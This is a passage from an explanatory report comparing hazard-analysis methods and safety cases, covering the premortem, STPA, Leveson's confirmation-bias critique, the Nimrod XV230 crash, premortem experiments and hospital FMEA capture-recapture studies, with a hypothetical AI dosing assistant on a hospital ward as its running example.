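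Another limit of STPA, which Leveson and Thomas acknowledge, is that the map doesn't normally show physical details such as which parts are close together or how a fire would spread. If the ward's main computer and its backup are in the same cupboard under a leaky pipe, the map wouldn't show it. And because STPA deals with the worst case, it doesn't show which scenarios are likely. The team can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but needs another method to estimate their probability.

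A team can start STPA before it has a detailed design. A HAZOP needs accurate diagrams, so teams usually hold one near the end of the design work, when changes cost more.

### The premortem: assuming the plan has failed

A team was planning to give advanced software to military air-campaign planners. One member said nothing during a long kickoff meeting until the leader asked everyone to imagine that the project had failed. That member then pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team used the shortcut, and the project went well.

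Klein (2007) tells this story in *Performing a Project Premortem* to show what the method is for. In both cases someone already knew something important and hadn't said it. An article in *McKinsey Quarterly* explains that a team tends to get on best at the start of a project, so raising problems then can seem disloyal. Even when the leader asks for honest criticism, people hold back to protect their own interests or someone else's.

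A premortem needs no diagram and very little training:

1. The leader makes sure that everyone knows the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, without talking to the others. They should include things that they would normally be too polite to say.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded all of them.
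5. Afterwards, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to improve the plan.

Klein contrasts the premortem, in which the leader declares that the project has failed and asks what *did* go wrong, with an ordinary critique, in which the leader asks what *might* go wrong. The change of tense is supposed to help because people may find it easier to explain an event than to predict one, an idea psychologists have tested in experiments. It is also supposed to make criticism more acceptable, since people are doing the exercise well when they find a good reason for the failure, rather than being negative by predicting it.

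Writing alone (step 3) keeps the first speaker from setting the direction for everyone else, and going round the table (step 4) gives quiet people a turn. A leader could do both while asking what might go wrong, without asking anyone to imagine a failure. So if a premortem produces a longer list, the imagined failure may not be the reason.

On the ward, the leader might say: "It's a year from now. A patient has died, and the hospital has switched off the assistant. What happened?" The answers might include:

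- "Management cut two pharmacist posts because the assistant was saving so much time."
- "At night we approve orders in batches, because one person is covering three wards."
- "The supplier updated the assistant in March, and nobody tested it again."
- "The junior doctors never learned to work out doses, so they couldn't tell that this one was wrong."

None of these came up in the FMEA, the HAZOP or the STPA above, though a thorough team might have reached some of them. They are about money, habits and decisions that haven't been made yet. The one about batches also shows that the pharmacist's check may not work as the safety case describes, which only someone who works nights would know. Klein's examples are similar. In one session, an executive said a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest in it faded when the chief executive retired.

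A premortem stops when everyone has read out their list, whether or not the list is complete. Nobody goes through the system part by part, so the team may come up with ten reasons involving the pharmacist and none involving the laboratory. If no one in the room knows that the assistant sometimes opens the wrong record, that failure probably won't come up. Klein suggests that project teams use the premortem to identify risks at the outset, and it suits that purpose better than it would suit checking every valve in a chemical plant. He also expects it to make people less overconfident about the plan and quicker to notice early signs of trouble.

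### Where each search begins and ends

With any of these methods, someone has to decide what counts as part of the system. Vesely and colleagues use the example of bad television reception. The upper atmosphere affects reception, but trying to analyze it fully would be hopeless, so the owner is better off working out the best way to point the antenna. The ward has the same problem with the company that supplies the AI assistant. If the team treats the company as outside the system, an untested update won't appear in the FMEA's list of steps or on the STPA map. It could still come up in a premortem, because no diagram restricts what people write down.

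The analyst also has to decide how much detail to go into. Vesely and colleagues call this the limit of resolution, and in a fault tree it determines where the branches end. If the aim is to calculate a probability, they suggest including the parts that have failure data. This is practical, but the most dangerous causes may be at a different level of detail.

| Method | Starting point | Prompt | When the search stops | Typical blind spot |
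|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | What could directly cause this? | Every branch has reached the chosen level of detail | Accidents that nobody chose to draw a tree for |
| FMEA | Each part or step | How could this fail, and what would happen? | Every part or step has its rows | Several failures at once |
| HAZOP | What each part should do | Guide words such as "less" and "late" | The team has used every relevant guide word on every part | Mistakes in the intended design; causes spread over several parts |
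| STPA | Losses, hazards and a map of who controls what | Four ways in which a command can be unsafe | The analyst has checked every command and explained how each harmful one could happen | Fire, leaks and other physical effects; anyone left off the map |
| Premortem | A plan that the team assumes has failed | Why did it fail? | Everyone has read out their reasons | Anything that nobody in the room knows or thinks of |

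## Why might an argument for safety hide the ways a system can fail?

A success argument and a fault tree can contain the same information, but writing each is a different job. Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT and co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, thinks people who have to argue for safety get worse at noticing danger. Hawkins describes her as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. Her criticism is partly about psychology and partly about deadlines and money. One of her main examples is a British military aircraft lost in 2006. Its safety case listed the fatal hazard, and officials had graded that hazard tolerable.

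### Leveson's argument

Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of lecture slides from about 2011, sets out the core of the argument:

1. Someone can always produce evidence that a system is safe, and an argument to go with it, even if the system is dangerous.
2. People focus on evidence that fits the goal they have set themselves, and interpret what they see to fit it too. This is confirmation bias.
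3. If the goal is to prove that a system is safe, people will concentrate on the evidence that it is and build their argument from that.
4. An argument for safety is therefore a bad basis for certifying a system.

The claims about goals and attention are psychological, and experiments could test them, but the claim that evidence of safety is always available doesn't depend on psychology. Even a very dangerous machine works properly most of the time, so there will be plenty of records of it working.

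Leveson would instead have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Suppose the team on the hospital ward runs its AI assistant on 2,000 past orders, and 40 of the drafts differ from the doses that senior doctors chose. Someone writing a success argument reports that 98% of the drafts matched and may, in good faith, put the other 40 down to differences in clinical judgement, which some of them will be. Someone trying to show that the assistant is dangerous starts with the 40. If nine of them are for children whose weight was entered in pounds, the second person is much more likely to find out.

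By the same reasoning, people whose goal is to show that a system is unsafe will exaggerate its dangers. They may spend days on differences that turn out to be harmless. That is acceptable if missing a hazard is far worse than raising a false alarm, as it usually is with drugs and aircraft. But someone eventually has to decide whether to use the system, and a one-sided case against it is no better a basis for that decision than a one-sided case for it.

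Some of the dispute is about definitions. Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. The kind of safety case Hawkins recommends would already include much of the search for failures that Leveson wants.

### Deadlines and money

Leveson's other complaints would apply even to people with no bias. In Communications of the ACM, Leveson and Thomas point out that many companies check whether a system is safe only after designing and building it. By then a major change is very expensive, so the company has a strong incentive to find a small patch and argue that the result is "safe enough". If the ward's team discovers the week before launch that the dose limit doesn't catch low doses, they will find a warning message on the pharmacist's screen much more attractive than new software. They can then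 list the warning as a safeguard in the safety case.

Writing the argument also takes time. Leveson's testimony on offshore drilling, *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* (MIT Energy Initiative), describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some of the criticism rests on false premises, such as the idea that companies only produce safety cases at the end of development. Researchers at York and Adelard, where much of the method comes from, have long told engineers to write the safety case alongside the design and keep it up to date. This answers the complaint about timing as a criticism of the method, but companies can still ignore the advice. Habli and colleagues worry that research papers give a simplified picture of what companies do.

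They take confirmation bias more seriously, calling it a credible criticism that deserves consideration. This is a concession, since all three work at York and have spent years developing safety cases. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) goes further and says that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to write.

### Do engineers see the bias at work?

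Leveson also worries about the people who read safety cases. On the System Safety mailing list, Andrew Rae reported her suggestion that a regulator who follows a company's argument falls into the company's way of thinking, when the regulator should be the company's adversary. In the same thread, *NYTimes* (2014), Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked in reply why the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer from the bias "in spades".

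An engineer in another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew assessors who worked mostly with safety cases and saw no sign of "a systematic bias" in them. They worked the same way as assessors in civil aviation, and some companies presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems. This is one person's impression of respected colleagues, and bias is hard to see from inside a profession. Even if the impression is right, it only shows that safety cases are no more prone to bias than aircraft certification.

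The same engineer did see biases that regulations create. An international software standard lets developers reuse old software in a new role if it is "proven in use", and the engineer thought the standard required too little evidence. A long record without accidents can be persuasive, as it was for the British aircraft.

A further message under the heading *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* allowed that people might wrongly conclude "acceptably safe" more often when they work from safety cases, at least in the American oil industry, but objected to calling the cause confirmation bias. The cause affects what to do about the problem. A different question may help if people overlook evidence because of the question in front of them, but if they overlook it because a customer is paying for a favourable answer, the customer has to change. The message also pointed out that a system can turn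 out to be acceptably safe even when the argument for its safety has many flaws.

### Accident rates and regulators

Peter Wilkinson regulated offshore oil and gas in the North Sea for Britain's Health and Safety Executive from 1991 to 2001, helped develop the safety-case rules there, and then led the design of Australia's offshore regulator. In a reply to Leveson's 2011 paper *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, under the same title, he objects most strongly to her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He says that she gives no source for this and that the published North Sea figures don't support it.

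Those figures can't settle the matter either way. They begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety-case rules came in, so we can't use them to compare before and after. Wilkinson also accepts that major accidents are too rare to give much data, and counts of everyday injuries are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

Leveson's favourite comparison is with the US Navy's nuclear submarines. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE, which Leveson credits with ending a long series of losses. Wilkinson doesn't find the comparison very useful. Detailed rules are practical for the submarines because one organisation runs a few classes of similar vessels, whereas many companies run offshore platforms and almost every platform is different.

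Wilkinson also cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the safety-case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations so systematically before. If that is right, having to write a safety case can lead to a better search for failures, the opposite of what Leveson expects. But Vectra was reviewing perceived benefits, and a company that has just spent heavily on a safety case may be inclined to think well of it. Habli and colleagues consider the evidence for the value of safety cases poor in general, because the main study relied on earlier literature and interviews.

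Wilkinson agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias. He thinks the answer is a capable regulator who rigorously challenges the safety case. He also thinks her paper gives this too little attention and relies too heavily on one disaster, the loss of the Nimrod.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, was flying over Helmand province in Afghanistan and had just refuelled from a tanker aircraft. Within 90 seconds, the crew received two warnings almost at once, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist near the tail, as Haddon-Cave recounts in a 2013 speech, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Judiciary of England and Wales). The crew couldn't reach the fire, and the aircraft had no automatic extinguisher there. About six minutes after the crew detected the fire, the aircraft broke apart, killing all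 14 people on board.

A military board of inquiry worked out the probable physical cause of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave then led an independent review of the wider causes, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The training company Parallel Project Training has republished his executive summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

The Nimrod had a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could restart engines in flight. It ran through the bottom of a compartment beside one of the fuel tanks. The duct's pipes reached about 400 degrees, and Journal of Petroleum Technology's *A "Normal" Accident* explains that this part of the duct was hot enough to ignite jet fuel without a spark. Fuel pipes with several couplings that could leak ran through the same compartment. Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had most likely overflowed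 from a tank during refuelling and reached the duct. On the ground, overflowing fuel fell onto the tarmac, but in flight it blew back along the aircraft and some got in through gaps between the panels.

Designers had introduced the dangerous features in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added a second hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. There were plenty of warnings. The rate of fuel leaks in the fleet rose from 0.5 per thousand flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000, but nobody was tracking it. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave said should have been a "wake up call". FlightGlobal reported that flight testing had also identified the risk of fuel escaping from a tank and reaching a hot pipe.

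### What the Nimrod's safety case contained

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. The Nimrod's took almost four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

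The safety case listed hazards, including H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot-air duct. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", in many cases with only a vague recommendation for more work. The two groups overlapped, and H73 was in both.

Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately didn't tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that this sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

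The ministry's team then dealt with the unfinished hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". Its leader, Baber, later said the team had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable" and should have graded it higher, which would have led to further action. Army Technology also quotes him calling the combination of fuel couplings and a hot pipe a "fundamental design flaw". The safety case also didn't address the missing fire extinguisher.

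The people who flew and serviced the Nimrods at their base in Scotland were the most likely to know how often the aircraft leaked, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

### How well the Nimrod fits Leveson's argument

Leveson overstates the inquiry's findings in her slides, where she writes that it placed "primary responsibility" for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave listed the safety case as one of seven steps that led to the loss, alongside poor design, old leaks that people had come to accept, heavier use, ageing equipment, budget cuts and the refuelling itself. He wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases, under the name "risk cases", and called them "invaluable". In her testimony, Leveson says more moderately that the inquiry cited safety cases as a major contributor.

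Haddon-Cave does share much of Leveson's concern that people interpret evidence to fit a conclusion. One of his dozen complaints about military safety cases is that they argue that an aircraft is safe instead of examining why its hazards might make it unsafe, which turns them into self-fulfilling prophecies. Almost everyone involved with the Nimrod assumed that it was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* repeats the review's answer to such reasoning, which is that someone looking only at past incidents could have called the space shuttle *Challenger* or the Piper Alpha platform safe the day before it exploded.

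But a search for failures had already put the hot duct on the Nimrod's hazard list. The company responsible for assessing that hazard didn't do so, and the ministry graded it wrongly. A team using only FMEA could have made the same mistake by listing the fire as a failure mode and giving it a low occurrence score. The Nimrod example therefore counts against careless failure searches as well as arguments that assume safety. Writing about the review in the London Review of Books, Pennington finds the same faults in a butcher's hazard analysis, which was a failure search from the start.

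A belief that the aircraft was safe may also have influenced the grading. The team had to judge the probability of a fire that had never happened on a Nimrod, and people who already thought the aircraft safe would lean towards "improbable". If that belief caused the harm, asking the team for a list of failures instead of an argument might not have helped, because they would have started with the same belief.

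Confirmation bias does not explain other parts of the story well. A company that deliberately conceals unfinished work knows the work is unfinished. Haddon-Cave also describes rushed work, a project manager who was too junior and had too little supervision, and a defence logistics organisation under pressure to cut costs by 20% in five years. These problems fit the half of Leveson's criticism that is about money.

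The safety case was also written decades after the aircraft entered service in 1969. The ministry had once expected to replace the aircraft in 2000, so an expensive redesign would have been hard to justify. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of York told Haddon-Cave that reconstructing the safety case that designers should have written decades earlier does more harm than good. They thought the writers should instead look for hazards in the aircraft as it is now and decide which to fix first. The accident is therefore better evidence about safety cases for old equipment than about those that engineers write during design.

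It is also a single accident, and people studied this safety case because the aircraft crashed. Nobody knows how many equally bad safety cases cover systems that have avoided an accident by luck, or how many hazards people fixed because of other safety cases.

Wilkinson's remedy, a regulator who challenges the argument, was missing here. QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser but didn't do the job, and Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness. But having a regulator doesn't guarantee a real challenge. Britain's railways had been using safety cases for several years by the time of the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to follow the paperwork without checking what was happening on the ground, and "seldom asked" whether the safety case itself was adequate.

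### Faulty reasoning in safety cases

Bad reasoning is easier to study than bias, because a reviewer can point to the line where an argument goes wrong. Habli and colleagues cite Greenwell's (2006) work on reviewing safety cases for known fallacies. In her slides, Leveson makes the much broader claim that most of the safety arguments she has seen in the literature are incorrect, but she gives no count or examples.

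Kelly, whose research helped to establish GSN, has described seven traps that authors of safety cases fall into, and Haddon-Cave recommends the list. Three of them show how an argument can hide a failure that its author knows about:

- An "apologetic" safety case explains away an uncomfortable fact so that nobody has to redesign anything. On the ward it might read: "The limit doesn't catch low doses, but that's OK because the pharmacist checks every order."
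- Some safety cases leave out the rough edges. A diagram may claim that all the identified hazards are under control and send the reader to the hazard log for details, when the log tells a more complicated story.
- A large, colourful diagram can give both its author and its readers too much confidence. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN diagrams that were yards long.

The claim about identified hazards would have been risky for the Nimrod because 40% of its listed hazards were still open. Kelly adds that a safety case needs someone who can write it and someone with the skill to attack its assumptions, and that the critic is often missing.

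Finding such faults in a safety argument doesn't show why the author made them. An apologetic argument could come from confirmation bias, a deadline or a manager who refused to pay for a redesign. Finding the faults also doesn't show that people reason better when they list the ways a system can fail.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made the psychological criticism of AI safety cases: he thinks writing one puts researchers in the frame of arguing that a model is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases written in-house by people who knew the equipment. An AI developer that followed this advice would have its own researchers write the safety case, so the people who know most about how the model could fail would spend their time arguing that it is safe.

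## Do people notice more failures when they are told to assume failure?

People who are told to assume failure tend to come up with more reasons why a plan might fail, and some evidence suggests the reasons are better. But there have been few experiments, and several of the best known measured how confident people felt rather than what problems they found. Only one compared people's lists with what had gone wrong in a real project.

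People who are given a list of possible failures can overlook how much is missing from it, as a 1978 experiment found.

### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), used a fault tree of the reasons a car might not start. Its seven main branches covered the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine trouble, vandalism and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cases in which a car won't start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

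If the tree doesn't show the ignition, every ignition fault belongs under "all other problems". Based on the answers of mechanics who saw the whole tree, that branch should have received about 44 of the 100 cases, but mechanics who saw the shortened tree gave it about 22, even though they must have known that cars have an ignition. People who weren't mechanics did much worse, and asking people to think about how complete the tree was only partly corrected the error.

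Even the mechanics, who knew the subject well, thought a shortened list of causes was much more complete than it was. Nobody had to name the missing causes, so we don't know how many the mechanics could have found if they had tried. A reviewer who reads "all credible hazards have been identified" in a safety case has to judge how much is missing, as the mechanics did, and could make the same mistake. Giving the reviewer the list of hazards may not help much if low doses aren't on it.

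Psychologists disagree about the cause. The usual explanation is availability, that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the missing branches no longer prompt any. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested this against two other explanations, ambiguity and credibility. The study varied how believable the story behind the tree was, and separately observed people generating causes for a fault.

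Ambiguity means that people may not be sure where a cause belongs. Someone who can't find an ignition branch might put a worn spark plug under "other engine problems" without having overlooked anything. Credibility means that people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Prompts such as HAZOP's guide words should help if causes don't come to mind. They would do less for a reviewer who trusts the list too much, who needs to know how it was compiled. If ambiguity explains most of the result, the mechanics overlooked less than it seemed.

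*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared people who knew more about the subject with people who knew less, again using a fault tree with branches missing. Those who knew more were more accurate, but they still didn't fully allow for the missing branches.

### The claim of a 30% gain

Klein supports the premortem with a single experiment, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). He writes that imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

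In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, as Collins explains in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence for the method. The researchers counted the reasons but didn't assess their quality, so the experiment doesn't support Klein's claim that people "correctly" identify more reasons.

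Suppose the hospital ward team would normally think of ten ways for its AI assistant to harm a patient. A gain of 30% would make it thirteen. The three extra might include the child's weight entered in pounds, or they might all be versions of "the pharmacist was too busy". A longer list has a better chance of including the failure that matters, but we can't work out how much better from its length.

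The 30% gain came from certainty, although Klein's term for what the experiment tested, "prospective hindsight", suggests that it came from looking back. People gave more reasons when they treated the event as certain than when it was only a possibility. If certainty is what helps, a leader who announces "this project is going to fail, so tell me why" should do about as well as one who says that it has already failed. Perhaps people who are asked about a possible failure spend some of their time thinking of reasons it won't happen.

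### Confidence in the plan

The experiment people cite most often for the premortem itself is Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. They had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The five conditions included doing a premortem, listing the plan's pros and cons, listing only its cons, and criticising it freely. According to Collins, the premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then thought of ways to improve the plan, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

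These results measure confidence, so they don't show whether the premortem group found more flaws or more serious ones. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had been overconfident in the plan. The later rise in confidence is also hard to interpret, because the students may have fixed the plan or may just have felt that they had. Klein, one of the researchers, devised the premortem method.

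Assuming failure may lower people's confidence even in a good plan. Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977) had people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explain why a patient might later have done something, such as contributing to the Peace Corps. The readers knew that the event was hypothetical, but they still thought it more likely after explaining it. Other psychologists have found the same effect with elections and sports results. So a team that spends ten minutes explaining a failure will probably expect failure more, whether or not its explanations are any good. By the same logic, an engineer who spends six months explaining why a system is safe will become surer that it is, which is close to what Leveson fears.

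In the conference poster *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students read an email from a university's IT department that gave everyone five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. One group did a premortem, in which they imagined that this plan had completely failed and listed reasons why. Another group imagined that it had completely succeeded and listed reasons why, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in either of the others, with a large effect size of 0.81. The students who explained a success ended up no different from the control group.

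That is mildly reassuring about success arguments, but each group had only about 18 students, and spending a few minutes on a password email is very different from working for months on a safety case with a launch deadline. The experiment also doesn't show whether *assuming* the failure matters, because no group listed things that might go wrong without assuming failure. The poster mentions "better idea generation" among its implications, but its reported results are ratings of confidence and understanding. In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or with a group, and whether they worked alone made no significant difference to their confidence.

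A much larger set of studies found that premortems reduced overconfidence but also led people to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, instead of their own skill or effort. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) had 2,345 people make predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set themselves health goals, or solve anagrams. Some then did a premortem, in which they imagined doing badly and gave reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. People who did the premortem were no more likely than the others to take steps to avoid failure, such as doing more research or changing their prediction.

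These people were working alone on their own goals, so the result may not carry over to a team checking a design. A safety team needs to hear about outside causes, since its design has to cope with them, but there is a danger that it will list only those. On the ward, it would be easier to write "the supplier sent us a bad update" than "I approve orders at night without working out the dose".

### Counting the risks and grading them

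A fairer test of the premortem compares it with another method that also asks what could go wrong. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or a method that asked for the worst-case scenario. The two methods produced about the same number of solutions and reasons the plan might fail. In another experiment, with 82 people and a complicated plan that was new to them, the premortem produced more reasons. So the premortem doesn't reliably produce more reasons than asking for the worst case. But the two methods produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, which suggests that a team could learn something by using both.

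The same series included a rare case in which people carried out their plans. Fifty-two army cadets, working in teams, completed six short field exercises. They checked half of their plans with a premortem and half with a standard military procedure. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less prone to fixation, and neither the planning nor the exercise took any longer. Fouls in a field exercise are far less serious than a patient's death, but unlike confidence ratings, they are actual outcomes.

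The best evidence that the premortem helps people find the right risks comes from Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016). They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and divided them at random into teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Collins describes what came next:

1. Every team received the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.
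2. The teams had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes.
3. A panel of senior faculty members, who didn't know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for how creative and how plausible it was. A "quality" risk had to score above 70 on both.
4. The panel also checked the lists against the history of the real project on which the scenario was based, looking for serious risks that the people running that project had missed.

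The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at identifying the risks that had unexpectedly caused problems in the real project. This second measure is close to a direct test of whether people catch overlooked failures.

The study used only one scenario, however, and 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams. Brainstorming is also a weak baseline. Engineers who search seriously for hazards use guide words or go through the steps one by one, and a premortem might do no better than those methods. We also can't be sure that imagining the failure made the difference, because people in a premortem usually also write alone and take turns speaking.

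Freeman and Cohen also graded quality, in an experiment on training US Army officers to look for the hidden assumptions in their reading of a battlefield, judge how reliable those assumptions were, and deal with conflicting evidence. Among the 43 officers who took part, those with the training produced more accurate arguments about a given assessment than those without it. The experiment didn't test assuming failure, but it does suggest that people can learn to question their own conclusions, which a premortem requires them to do with hardly any training.

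Reports from working teams are more positive, but they have no comparison group. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. The reviewers, themselves practitioners, credit the method with greatly improving the teams' ability to identify risks. They may be right, but we don't know what those teams would have found with another method.

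Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through the early part of a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 different reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent that. One common worry was that the game was too complicated, with too many levels or branching paths. Yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs. Teams wrote the problem down and went ahead anyway, much as the Nimrod's assessors did with the hot-air duct.

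### Changing the question in a real safety case

Chris Hobbs works at BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars, trains and medical devices. In *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, an interview on the podcast Embedded, he describes a game that shows people their own confirmation bias. He gives them the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and asks for the rule, which is that each number must be larger than the one before. They may test as many further numbers as they like. They try 12, 14 and 16, hear that all three fit, and wrongly announce that the rule is even numbers. Some customers have gone past 40 this way. Eventually somebody says 137 to be awkward, and that fits too.

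Hobbs suspected that safety cases encourage the same habit, so he ran an experiment to find out whether the notation engineers use for a safety argument influences its structure. In a later paper, *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), he cites the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN, the notation with claims in rectangles, leads to confirmation bias. He thinks this happens because an analyst who uses GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. Even if notation affects structure, it may not affect safety, because two engineers can structure an argument differently and overlook the same hazard. An experiment on safety would have to count the hazards that engineers overlook.

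QNX's experience is more informative. The company wrote safety cases for its operating system in six of the seven years from 2010 to 2016. It wrote each one in GSN for the auditors and again for its own engineers as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that quantifies doubts. The auditors were satisfied every time. For the 2018 version, the company kept GSN but asked its engineers to record every doubt they had about the system's safety, then tried to eliminate the doubts one by one. This turned up more than twenty problems that the earlier safety cases had missed.

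One of them concerned an automatic check for errors in new code. Programmers had to publish the results whenever they submitted a change for review. In previous years, someone had asked whether they were doing so. The programmers said they were, and a sample of reviews supported this. In 2018 the question was instead whether anyone could think of a time when they hadn't, and some programmers could. If a reviewer sent the code back for changes, people didn't always publish new results for the revised version. This had bothered those programmers for some time, but it had seemed too small to report.

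The team was also unsure whether the faults that engineers deliberately introduced to test the system resembled the random errors that occur in real use. They didn't, so the company began making the tests more realistic.

Hobbs points out that the company's auditors could have found the problems he describes without the new question, but they didn't. Still, this is one company's account of its own work. No second team asked the old questions about the 2018 version, and after six rounds almost any new question might have produced new answers. Some of the problems were trivial, but others took long enough to fix that QNX had to send its certification body thirteen formal requests, each with a plan for correcting the problem. Most of the doubts the engineers raised didn't reveal a problem, and Hobbs doesn't say how much time those took.

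The programmers already knew about the missing results and, like the silent team member in Klein's story, needed a question that prompted them to say so. Assuming failure may work, when it does, in large part because it gets people to report problems they already know about. Hawkins argues that better safety cases don't require new notations, and the QNX example fits that view, since the company kept its diagrams and changed what it asked people.

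A team about to put a system into use has good reason to spend half an hour assuming that the system has failed, because doing so will probably add to its list of possible failures. But even if the list grows by a third and the team becomes less sure of its plan, the list may still omit the failure that actually happens.

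## How many hazards do engineering methods find, and how many do they miss?

FMEA, HAZOP and STPA can miss many hazards, even though they take a team through the whole system in order. They should still do better than a premortem, which depends on what participants happen to think of. When researchers tested such methods in hospitals, two teams working on the same process shared only about a third of their findings, and FMEA teams missed between a third and two-fifths of the incidents that staff had reported. The methods may work better in chemical plants, though the most encouraging figure comes from a consultancy that sells HAZOPs.

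### Two teams, one process

In 2009, researchers recruited two teams from two large teaching hospitals in the same NHS trust. Each team did its own FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics whose levels in the blood need checking. A later paper on the same project, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, reports that both teams correctly identified the main steps of the process, which matched those found by a researcher who had shadowed pharmacists for two weeks and watched nurses prepare the drugs.

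The teams agreed much less about what could go wrong. Each listed 50 failures, and only 17 were on both lists. They also scored the failures very differently, so they would have dealt with them in different orders.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it also found 34% of all the failures, the 50 it found would imply a total of about 147. Between them the teams listed 83 different failures, so by this reasoning they missed about 64 more. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area from how many they catch twice.

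In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues applied capture-recapture to a London service where pharmacists look after people taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One team did a healthcare version of FMEA. The other used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a kind of brainstorming in which a facilitator goes through the steps asking questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. The teams worked on the same day, in the same room, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks.

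The FMEA team listed 72 risks and the SWIFT team 61. If a partial match counts as half, the FMEA team found 37% of the SWIFT team's risks, and the SWIFT team found 32% of the FMEA team's. Potts and colleagues estimate there were about 190 risks in all. The two lists together contain about 110 distinct risks, which would leave about 80 that neither team found.

The teams didn't agree on the serious risks either. The FMEA team gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further work. The SWIFT team had a partial match for five of these and a full match for none. The seven it missed included recording the wrong dose and losing track of patients who don't turn up.

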